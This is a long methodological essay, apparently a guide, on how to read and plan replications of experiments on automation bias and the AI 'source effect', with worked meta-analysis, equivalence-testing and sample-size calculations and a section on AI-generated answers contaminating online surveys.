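In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues predicted that physicians with more positive views of AI would be more influenced by its labels, but neither their attitudes nor their ratings of the AI's reliability made a significant difference. The researchers suggest that unconscious attitudes, which they did not measure, may have played a part. A simpler possibility is that the sample was too small. With 105 people, a study has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.27 or more (own calculation), and the result for positive attitudes was not far from significance (p = 0.073).

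Physicians sometimes respond differently from the public. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Training may protect people when they can use it to check the advice, which would reconcile this result with the Deusto results. The physicians in the Deusto task knew nothing about the drug except what they learned from the recoveries they saw. Giving the same physicians a familiar and an unfamiliar diagnosis would test this explanation.

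### Radiologists and an age-guessing task

Changes to the analysis can also make an effect seem to disappear. In an experiment by Andrew Caplin and colleagues, online participants looked at photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with or without help from an AI. Less accurate participants gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate participants, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained more.

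A separate analysis of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays had found that unassisted performance did not consistently predict who gained from AI. This could mean that the age-guessing result does not apply to experts. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) suggests that the results could also differ because Caplin and colleagues had analysed accuracy and calibration together, while the radiologist analysis tested performance alone.

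Martin used data on all 227 radiologists from the same source. The table shows how the gain from AI changed, in percentage points, with each one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy or calibration.

| Analysis | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration alone | – | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both together | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | 0.49 (p = 0.026) |

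Accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. Their accuracy left them less to gain from the AI, but their calibration helped them gain more, so each effect looked smaller when measured without the other. The figures imply that a radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy was about 0.7 standard deviations above average in calibration. Without adjusting for calibration, the effect of accuracy should then be about −0.69 + 0.7 × 0.49, or −0.34, which matches the table (own calculation).

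This explanation has an advantage over the Dutch one because the joint analysis came from the earlier experiment, not from a search for a way to rescue the result. The evidence is still modest. Martin did not preregister the analysis, and he co-wrote the age-guessing study. Neither effect was significant in the largest of the three groups of radiologists, and the effect of calibration lost significance under two other ways of measuring it. The estimates stayed in the expected direction in all of these checks.

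The failure to replicate was also less clear than it looks from the p-values, because with accuracy alone, the estimate already pointed the same way as in the age-guessing study and narrowly missed significance. Testing a new group of radiologists would be a stronger test than analyzing these 227 further.

### People checking an AI's answers

An explanation can also cast doubt on a positive result that later studies fail to match. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can check the answers of an AI that knows more than they do. In an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

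Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The same pattern appeared in a replication dataset. They proposed that participants may have succeeded with a simpler strategy, giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This would let a person and a model outperform either alone even if the person never noticed a mistake by the model.

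The reanalysis cannot establish this by itself, because people probably ask more follow-up questions when a question is hard, and they would get more hard questions wrong whether or not the conversation helped. But the explanation can be tested. If it is right, the advantage should shrink when participants have no relevant knowledge of their own.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that were hard for non-specialists, using a model that answered 75% of them correctly. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

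These results fit the explanation, but the new studies also changed the model, the questions and the participants, and any of these changes could account for the weaker results. A cleaner test would give each participant some questions within their own field and some outside it, with the same model and instructions. If the explanation is right, participants should outperform the model only on the questions within their field.

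## Weigh the pair against the other evidence

An original study and its replication are usually just two of many experiments on the same claim. The others can show whether the first estimate was unusual and how much the effect varies between settings, and both affect how surprising a null result is. Reviewers often combine experiments by counting how many found an effect, but this can mislead even if every experiment was sound.

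### Nine studies against four

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. It reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In all four studies that did not find it, domain experts did tasks from their own work. Most of the others used online workers, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no incentive to check the advice.

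A split of nine significant results to four null ones does not show that the studies disagree. If the effect were identical in all 13 and each had 70% power, nine significant results would be the most likely outcome. With 30% power, a majority of the 13 would be significant only about 6% of the time, even though the effect was real in every study. Adding more studies with the same power would lower that chance further, to well under 1% with 51 studies (own calculation).

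The count also depends on how reviewers label each study. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes clinicians as "significantly more confident" with AI support, but the p-value is 0.058. Reviewers who relied on the wording would count this as an effect, even though it is a null by the usual 0.05 threshold.

The survey has similar problems. It lists nine studies, but one appears twice, so there are only eight, and the breakdown by participant type covers ten. The introduction cites one of the nine as having found little or no automation bias.

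### What two of the null results measured

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) is one of the four studies that Ziadeh and Knoche count as finding no automation bias. In it, 24 intensive-care clinicians each chose treatments for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had no AI advice for the first patient and saw an AI's recommendation for the other three. They matched the AI's choice in about 42% of decisions with its advice and 33% without it.

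The difference is about 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −14 to 30. If the advice had raised agreement by 20 points, the study would have had only about a 43% chance of detecting it (own calculation, treating decisions as independent). The researchers also could not tell which treatment was right, so they could not count commission errors. They chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done, but that does not necessarily make the advice wrong.

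Another of the four, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), used records of real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A program gave each case a risk score and flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong.

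Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake. They were evidently using other information, but the mistaken flags may still have influenced them. To find out, we would need to know how many of the same cases they would have investigated without a flag. The overall rate was about 45%, but the wrongly flagged cases were probably riskier than average, so we can't measure the flags' influence by comparing 57% with 45%.

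The evidence on omission errors is better. Staff investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been flagged, however low the displayed score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers could still see the original records and had learned to make decisions before the program existed. New staff might behave differently.

### What the link to expertise would need

If the survey's breakdown is correct, automation bias appeared in three of seven studies of experts doing their own work and in all seven other studies. A split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time if automation bias had nothing to do with expertise (own calculation, using Fisher's exact test). But Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies on many features, including the type of data, the difficulty of the task and the kind of prediction. With so many features and so few studies, at least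 one feature is likely to correlate with the results by chance.

Differences in sample size could produce the same pattern. Suppose wrong advice raises the error rate from 20% to 35% in both experts and online workers. An experiment with 300 online workers per condition would detect this increase 99% of the time, and one with 60 experts per condition would detect it 46% of the time. With seven studies of each group, we should then expect about seven significant results for online workers and about three for experts (own calculation), which matches the pattern in the survey.

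To accept the link, a reader would need an effect size and standard error from every study, measured on the same scale, and the survey gives neither. The reader would also need to know how often the AI was wrong and how hard its mistakes were to spot. Ziadeh and Knoche complain that only one of the studies reported how complex its task was. Even with all this information, the effect of expertise could not be separated from the effects of the task, the stakes and the payment unless the same experts did both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

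There are also clear exceptions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 45.5% when the suggestions were wrong. For the least experienced group, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience reduced the problem, but wrong suggestions still badly misled experts doing familiar work.

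Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that other radiologists made the opposite mistake, giving AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Knowing that a group's members are experts is therefore not enough to predict how they will respond.

### Averaging the studies

A meta-analysis combines the studies' estimates, so a small study that narrowly misses significance still counts toward the result. The table shows estimates of the source effect, in percentage points, from five invented studies. Two are significant and three are not.

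| Participants | Estimate | Standard error | Weight, one common effect | Weight, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 4 | 8% | 15% |
| Online workers | 7 | 2 | 34% | 26% |
| Civil servants | 1 | 2 | 34% | 26% |
| Nurses | 6 | 4 | 8% | 15% |
| Cadets | 0 | 3 | 15% | 20% |

If the true effect were the same in all five, the usual weights, w = 1/SE², would give an average of 4.2 points. The next step is to check whether the estimates vary more than chance would explain. This uses the statistic

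Q = sum of (estimate − average)²/SE².

If the true effect were the same in all five studies, Q would be about 4, one less than the number of studies. It is 10.5 (p = 0.03), so the true effect probably differs between groups.

A random-effects meta-analysis treats each study's true effect as a draw from a distribution with variance τ² (tau squared). A common estimate is

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw].

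This gives 6.48/0.539, or 12.0, so the true effects have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The weights become 1/(SE² + τ²), which are more equal because even a very large study measures the effect in only one setting. The new average is 4.7 points with a standard error of 2.0, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7. (A correction for having so few studies widens this to between −1.1 and 10.4.)

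That interval is for the average effect across settings. To predict the true effect in one new setting, the analyst has to add the variation between settings:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

The multiplier t is 3.18 here instead of 1.96, because five studies give only a rough estimate of τ². The resulting interval runs from −8 to 17 points. (The prediction interval for a replication's estimate, which we used earlier to compare two studies, assumed that the true effect was the same in both.) On average, people in these studies relied more on advice labelled as a machine's, but the effect could easily be zero or reversed in the next group tested.

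Heterogeneity also changes the comparison between an original study and its replication. In the earlier invented example, the original estimate was 10 points and replication B's was 1 point, a difference of 2.0 standard errors. If true effects vary between settings with a variance (τ²) of 12, the variance of the difference grows by 2τ², or 24. The difference is then only 1.4 standard errors (p = 0.17), so the two results no longer clearly conflict.

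Meta-analysis can directly test the kind of explanation the survey offers. In the invented data, the source effect averages 8.0 points among students and online workers and 1.5 points in the other three groups. The difference is 6.5 points with a standard error of 2.4, assuming no further variation within each category. This tests the difference itself, which counting significant results does not do. But it can't show that expertise is the cause, because any other feature that separates the first two studies from the last three could also explain the difference.

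Five studies are also too few to estimate precisely how much effects vary. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true effects runs from zero to about 14 points (own calculation). A non-significant Q is therefore weak evidence that a small group of studies is consistent.

### Studies that nobody published

A meta-analysis of published studies can overestimate an effect if nonsignificant results are less likely to be published. Suppose 100 teams study a true effect of 3 points, each with a standard error of 4. About 11 get a significant positive result, and all of these are published. Of the other 89, only one in five is published. The 29 published studies will average about 5.1 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 3.7 to 6.6, which excludes the true effect (own calculation). Adding more studies selected in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

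Random-effects weights can make this worse, because they give small studies more influence, and small studies need large estimates to reach significance. In the table above, the students' estimate of 12 points gets 15% of the weight in the random-effects average, compared with 8% if all the studies are assumed to share one common effect.

One family of corrections uses the relationship between estimates and standard errors. If small studies report larger effects, the analyst fits a line and extends it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. For the five invented studies, this reduces the estimate to 0.1 points, but the 95% interval runs from −22 to 22 (own calculation), which is too wide to tell us much about the effect. The line may also mislead, because small studies can have larger effects for good reasons, such as closer supervision of participants.

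Another method, the selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results were to be published and adjusts the average effect accordingly. It needs many studies, and its accuracy depends on whether the assumed form of selection is right. Neither method can correct for a faulty outcome measure.

Small samples are common in this field, and they make all these problems harder to fix. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for the protective effect of more advanced training. Its analysis included only 20 residents, and the researchers say that larger studies should check the result. Such a large effect from so few people would probably shrink in a larger study. Larger experiments are possible when the task can run online. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), for example,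 randomised 2,784 people in a study of how they respond to AI suggestions.

Sharing trial-level data would help even when samples are small, because other researchers could then calculate every study's error rate with the same denominator.

### Replications of online experiments

A project that commits to publishing its replications whatever they show avoids this kind of selection in the new results. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues, reports such a project. It started with 41 social science experiments run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. All 41 had appeared in one prestigious journal between 2015 and 2018 and had reported a significant result.

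To choose which experiments to repeat, they had 162 social scientists bet on whether each result would replicate. They then repeated the 12 experiments with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. On average, the new samples were 3.5 times as large as the originals.

Of the 26 replications, 14 found a significant effect in the original direction, including ten of the 12 that traders in the market favoured and four of the 12 they doubted. Replication effects averaged 45% of the original size. Among the successful replications, they averaged about 70%, so even effects that were probably real had been overestimated.

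Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual studies. When the researchers used prediction intervals instead of significance, 15 of the 26 replications succeeded, nearly the same number as under the significance test. But the two methods disagreed about nine studies: four successes became failures and five failures became successes. When the researchers pooled each original with its replication, 16 of the combined results were significant, though they warn that such pooled estimates are probably too high.

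As a rough starting point based on the project's results, a reader who hasn't yet seen a replication might expect a published automation bias effect from a similar online experiment to be about half its reported size. This is only an average, and readers should reduce the estimate less when the original evidence is stronger. In Holzmeister and colleagues' data, results with lower original p-values replicated more often (a correlation of −0.40 between p-value and success). The nine-country study found strong evidence for the testing label's effect, so it is unsurprising that the effect reappeared among cadets.

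### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings about advice from algorithms seem to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it did better than they did. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that laypeople followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation.

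Both findings can be true. Logg and colleagues' main experiments tested the source effect by comparing an algorithm with another person. Dietvorst and colleagues tested what happens after people see an algorithm make mistakes, often when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues also found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. A replication that switched from one comparison to the other could easily get a null result without contradicting either paper.

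They also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The cadets' general reluctance to change their answers may be another example of a difference between populations.

Reviewers give conflicting explanations of when people show automation bias and when they show algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, which have an answer that people could in principle know now, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions about the future. Ziadeh and Knoche observe that, in their review, most studies that found automation bias involved predictions about the future, and suggest that the difficulty of such tasks may increase the bias. Both patterns come from sorting published studies after the fact. A direct test would randomly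 assign people to diagnostic or predictive tasks.

### Two trials with professionals

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the source effect with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's answers, a checklist of which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was either 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the suggestion as coming from an AI or a human colleague, and measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

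With a harsh suggestion, the average gap was about 1.4 marks under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the gap by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 marks, but the raw averages differ by only 0.20 marks, or 14%. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics usually changes little in a randomised experiment of this size, so the discrepancy between the regression estimate and the raw difference needs an explanation. The regression estimate has a p-value below 0.01, so its standard error is at most 0.12 marks. If the raw difference has a standard error of 0.12 marks, it is not significant (own calculation).

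The AI label made no significant difference when the suggestion was lenient. Goulas and colleagues conclude that deference to AI depends on the direction of its error. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the harsh and lenient effects.

The teachers were experts doing a familiar task, so this trial is another exception to the survey's pattern. The task was also unusually easy to check. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou cautions that real grading is more complex and involves repeated use of AI tools, and that teachers in other countries may respond differently.

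A trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested a different claim. They asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, to diagnose six written cases with help from a language model. For half the physicians, the model's advice contained deliberate mistakes in three of the cases. These physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who received only correct advice.

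The trial is evidence that wrong advice harms trained physicians compared with right advice. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from being misled, because the second group also had more correct help. A third group with no advice would separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. Because every physician had the training, the trial also cannot show whether training helps, which Kahn and colleagues would need to know to explain the cadets' low error rate.

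| Study | Main comparison | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | Wrong mark labelled as AI or human | Source effect, with the direction of the error as a moderator |
| Qazi and colleagues | Some wrong AI advice or none | People follow wrong advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right or wrong AI advice, by experience | People follow wrong advice, with experience as a moderator |
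| Logg and colleagues | Same advice labelled as algorithm or person | Source effect, and a difference between professionals and laypeople |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Correct and mistaken scores | People follow wrong advice |

The cadets' null result on the source effect belongs with the results in the first and fourth rows and the Dutch school-board experiments. The effect is positive for laypeople judging numerical advice and for teachers with harsh marks, close to zero for Dutch citizens, and negative for Dutch civil servants. The outcomes are too different to pool, but the mixed signs suggest that the source effect varies a great deal between settings, which is consistent with a value near zero among cadets.

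## Plan a replication whose null result would be informative

A research team decides most of what a null result can show before anyone takes part. The example here is a new test of the source effect in the aircraft task, with both cadets and civilians.

### Choose one effect and define it

The team should name one primary effect in advance, because a study that tests several real effects will often miss at least one. It should then write down exactly what quantity it will estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. For this study, it could be:

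*The difference, in percentage points, between how often participants abandon a correct first answer after wrong advice from an "AI algorithm" and how often they do so after the same wrong advice from a "human analyst".*

Under this wording, the denominator includes only trials where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. Participants give the first answer before they see the advice, so restricting the analysis to these trials doesn't undo the random assignment of labels.

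The definition also has to include how the study describes the adviser's testing, because the direction of the source effect in the nine-country study depended on that description. The replication team could describe every source as well tested, because a system in actual use should be.

### Set the smallest effect of interest

There are three common ways to justify the smallest effect of interest, and they can give very different answers.

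One way to choose the smallest effect worth acting on is to compare the cost of errors with the cost of preventing them. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a year, a hospital's program contradicts a clinician who was right, and each resulting error costs $2,000. If a new display that removed the source effect cost $100,000 a year, it would have to prevent at least 50 errors to pay for itself. The smallest effect worth acting on would then be 50 in 1,000, or 5 percentage points. If each error cost $20,000, it would be 0.5 percentage points.

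*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives a real example of how to choose a smallest effect of interest. Viamonte, Ball and Kilgore studied cognitive training that cost $247.50 per person for drivers aged 75 or older. They found that training everyone would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a collision by 25%, so a later trial could use that reduction as its smallest effect of interest.

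Theory can also supply the figure. The same chapter describes a study of 22 women by Burriss and colleagues, who tested the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile phase to attract men. Redness did increase, but too little for men to see, so the result counted against the theory. Theories of automation bias rarely imply such a threshold. For example, the idea that people follow a machine to save effort doesn't predict how many more errors they will make when the adviser is a machine.

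The third way is to ask what the original study could have detected. The small telescopes test uses the effect that the original had 33% power to detect, and the chapter also suggests the smallest estimate that could have reached significance. Both depend on the original's sample size, not on how large an effect would matter. In the nine-country study, the estimate for the testing label had a standard error of 0.4 points, so the two thresholds are about 0.6 and 0.8 points. Excluding a source effect of 0.6 points would take more than 50,000 eligible trials per label (own calculation). This method is a reasonable fallback if the original study was small, but it can require needless precision if the original was large.

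For a study meant to inform decisions about AI advisers, the margin is best based on the consequences of errors. The rest of the example uses a margin of 5 points. The chapter recommends setting the margin in raw units, because a margin in standard deviations depends on how much the answers vary in the sample.

### Calculate the sample size

The study should have a good chance of passing an equivalence test if the source effect is absent. If the true difference is zero, the number of independent observations needed under each label for 80% power is

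n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / Δ²,

where p is the base rate of following wrong advice and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold for each one-sided test. The 1.28 comes from splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two margins, 10% each. With a base rate of 20%, a margin of 5 points requires 0.32 × 8.56 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 observations per label.

The next table compares this with two other goals, all at 80% power (own calculation).

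| Margin | To detect an effect as large as the margin | To exclude the margin if the true effect is zero | To exclude the margin if the true effect is 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,090 per label | 1,100 per label | 1,300 per label |
| 3 points | 2,940 per label | 3,050 per label | 5,000 per label |

Excluding an effect of a given size takes about as much data as detecting one. But Pawel and colleagues note that showing the absence of an effect typically requires a larger sample than showing its presence. One reason is that replicators usually plan to detect the original estimate, which may be much larger than the smallest effect that matters. The cancer biology project planned its replications this way.

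If an original study reported a source effect of 10 points, a replication would need only about 290 observations per label for 80% power to detect it. But at that sample size, the 90% interval would extend about 5.5 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

A one-sided test, which can detect only whether people follow the machine more, would reduce the 1,100 to about 790. But civil servants in the Dutch experiments followed the algorithm less than they followed the consultants, so a team studying a new population has good reason to test both directions.

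The original study may itself have a null result, like the cadets' source effect. *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022) compares two methods for calculating a replication's sample size from such a study.

### Convert trials into people

The team now needs 2,200 eligible trials from each population. In the original task, only five of the ten trials were easy enough for participants to check the advice. Some of those five came without advice, and half the advice was right. If cadets' first answers were correct 77% of the time, as in practice, each cadet would provide about 1.7 eligible trials. The study would need about 1,300 cadets, but the course that supplied the West Point sample had 529.

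Making all ten trials checkable and giving advice in every one would raise the yield to about 3.9 trials per cadet and reduce the requirement to about 570 cadets. Making the advice wrong more often might also raise the yield, but it could change the behaviour under study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

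If the source effect varies between people, the team should allow for a design effect. With a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises to about 730 cadets. For civilians whose first answers are right only 52% of the time, it rises to about 980 (own calculation). The images add uncertainty too, and simulating the whole experiment is often easier than finding a formula that covers both people and images. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes a method.

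In the West Point study, 44.6% of the invited cadets took part, so recruiting 730 would mean inviting more than 1,600. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, accepts limited resources as a legitimate reason for a smaller sample if researchers report which effects the study could detect and how wide its interval is likely to be. He also describes a teacher who repeats a study with a class every year and plans from the start to combine the results. This approach would suit an annual course like the one at West Point, if the team committed to publishing the combined result whatever the early results were.

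### Recruit the original population again

To separate the effects of population and date, the team should test civilians like those in the original study at the same time as the cadets, with the same images and wording. The table shows what each combination of results would mean. "Excluded" means that the 90% interval lies inside the 5-point margin.

| | Effect found in cadets | Effect excluded in cadets |
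|---|---|---|
| **Effect found in civilians** | The original finding holds and extends to cadets. | The effect still exists in civilians, so the date cannot explain its absence in cadets. The populations probably differ. |
| **Effect excluded in civilians** | The effect may be specific to cadets, which few theories predict. Check for differences in how the groups took part. | The original estimate was probably too high, or the effect has faded since then. |

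The bottom-right result leaves two explanations because nobody can go back and test civilians in 2022. It is still much more informative than a null result in cadets alone, since it makes any special feature of cadets an unlikely explanation.

To claim that the populations differ, the team must test the difference between the two source effects. With 1,100 eligible trials per label in each population, the test would have 80% power only for a difference of about 7 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 2,000 trials per label in each population (own calculation). If the team cannot collect that many, it should make the separate estimates its main result and treat the comparison as exploratory.

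Kahn and colleagues suggest studying non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and officers later in their careers. Each of these studies would be easier to interpret if it also tested a civilian group.

### Check that the task can produce the effect

Participants must be able to tell that the wrong advice is wrong. Practice accuracy in the nine-country study was close to chance, so a new study could let everyone keep practising until they identify most aircraft correctly. But the task shouldn't become so easy that nobody needs advice. Researchers can run a pilot study to check that participants' first answers are usually right and that they still follow wrong advice about 20% of the time.

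The team also needs a positive control, and the design already includes the simplest one. Participants should change their answers far more often when the advice contradicts them than when it agrees. If they don't, they are not using the advice.

This control can't show that participants noticed who gave the advice. The testing label could help show this, but its effect in the nine-country study was only 1.7 points. A stronger label could say the adviser was right in nine of ten earlier cases, or in only six. The team could add a few trials with this label at the end, where they can't affect the main results, and use the pilot to confirm that the effect is large.

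Participants should also answer a question about the instructions before the main trials, and anyone who misunderstands them can read them again. At the end, participants should be asked who advised them. Their answers are more useful for interpreting the result than for excluding people, because excluding everyone who forgot the source of the advice would leave a sample unusually interested in that source.

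### Protect the data from careless and machine-generated answers

The civilians would probably take part online, where some answers may now come from AI. In an abstract reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes building an autonomous program that answers surveys. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

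*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a preregistered study of how common such programs are among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its automated check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of the flagged answers looked like the work of older, simpler bots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of AI, and panels that recruit their own members had the best answers.

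According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* (2026), the survey company Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Given those counts, the tool could still miss up to about 2% of surveys completed by the five AI systems tested (own calculation), and other systems may be harder to catch. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool.

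Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make a similar complaint about Westwood, who has withheld his program's code. They also argue that he conflates people who get help from a chatbot with programs that could join a panel and go undetected for months. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their letter. Independent tests would help settle the dispute.

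People who use chatbots to answer surveys seem to be a more common problem. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 participants in total and found that AI helped write from under 10% of answers on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced its use but didn't necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI help in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies.

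The aircraft task is less exposed to AI contamination than most surveys, because participants choose between two answers within seconds and write nothing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates the risk as highest for text-heavy tasks and lower for supervised studies. But it describes browser-based cognitive tasks, such as this one, as an emerging vulnerability.

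The team can estimate how much contamination would shrink the measured effect, which falls in proportion to the share of answers that ignore the source label. A true source effect of 6 points would appear as 5.9 points if 1% of answers ignored the label, 5.0 if 16% did, and 1.2 if 80% did. Contamination at the level of the better panels therefore could not explain a null result, but the highest level that Xu and Malkin found could.

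It could also create a false difference between the populations if civilians took part online and cadets in a classroom. Supervising both groups would avoid this. If that is too expensive, the team should use a panel that recruits its own members and set exclusion rules based on behaviour in the practice rounds, before anyone sees a label. The team should report the results with and without the excluded participants.

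### Agree in advance on what would count as failure

For a registered report, a journal reviews the research question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and the procedure works. Ordinary preregistration creates a public record of the plan but doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish a null result. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, several journals that publish registered reports require a sample that could also demonstrate the absence of an effect.

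*Replication report resources*, a teaching guide, shows that this requirement is easy to overlook. It applies a registered report checklist to a planned replication of Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion. The plan specifies its hypothesis, statistical tests and exclusions, and proposes 250 people in each of four conditions, which gives 99% power to detect the original difference of about 14 percentage points.

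The plan says that a smaller effect "may be of limited theoretical interest" but gives no threshold. Its main test compares two groups of 500. If about half of the participants choose the algorithm and there is no true difference, the study has 80% power to exclude effects of about 9 percentage points or more (own calculation). Without a threshold, readers can't judge whether that is enough. According to the guide, there is also little scope for the manipulation to fail, because each person sees only one condition. But participants could still overlook the algorithm's mistakes, and a question about its accuracy would check for that.

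The original researchers should help plan the replication. *The best time to argue about what a replication means* (2020) urges both sides to agree on the design and state their expectations beforehand, to avoid a stalemate over the results. Data Colada suggests that researchers who believe in a finding but can't afford to repeat the study should specify the exact conditions under which they predict the finding will occur.

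For the aircraft study, Horowitz and Kahn could state whether they expect a source effect in cadets, in which direction, and what result would change their minds. They and the replicators should also agree on the margin, the exclusions and the positive control. If they cannot agree, each side can publish its predictions before the data arrive, so that readers know which objections were made before the results.

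### Decide whether to stop early

A sequential design lets researchers analyse the data at planned points and stop if the answer is already clear. They need a stricter threshold at each point, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the overall false-positive risk to about 8%.

How many trials a sequential design saves depends on the true effect. Suppose the team checks the data once, halfway through, and uses the same thresholds then and at the end. To keep 80% power for the equivalence test, it must be ready to collect about 1,230 eligible trials per label instead of 1,100. If the true effect is 10 points, the study will almost always stop halfway. If the effect is zero, it will stop early only about a quarter of the time, and the average sample will be nearly as large as in the fixed design (own calculation).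 An early check is therefore most useful to a team that thinks the original finding may well be right.

### Word the conclusion before seeing the data

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to state the margin whenever they report an equivalence test and to avoid claiming that there is "no effect", because effects smaller than the margin always remain possible. If the data exclude neither zero nor the smallest effect of interest, the result is inconclusive.

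The sentences below use invented results. The first is based on 300 eligible trials per label, and the other two on 1,100. The original study is the invented one from earlier, with an estimate of 10 points and a standard error of 4.

- **An inconclusive null:** "Participants followed wrong advice 2 points more often when it came from the AI (90% interval −3.4 to 7.4), which is inconclusive because the data exclude neither zero nor our preset margin of 5 points."
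- **An informative null:** "The difference was 1 point (90% interval −1.8 to 3.8), so we reject source effects of 5 points or more in either direction, but smaller effects remain possible."
- **A contradiction of the original:** "Our estimate is 9 points below the original (95% interval for the gap 0.5 to 17.5, p = 0.04), which is more than chance would readily explain, but this comparison does not show why the results differ."
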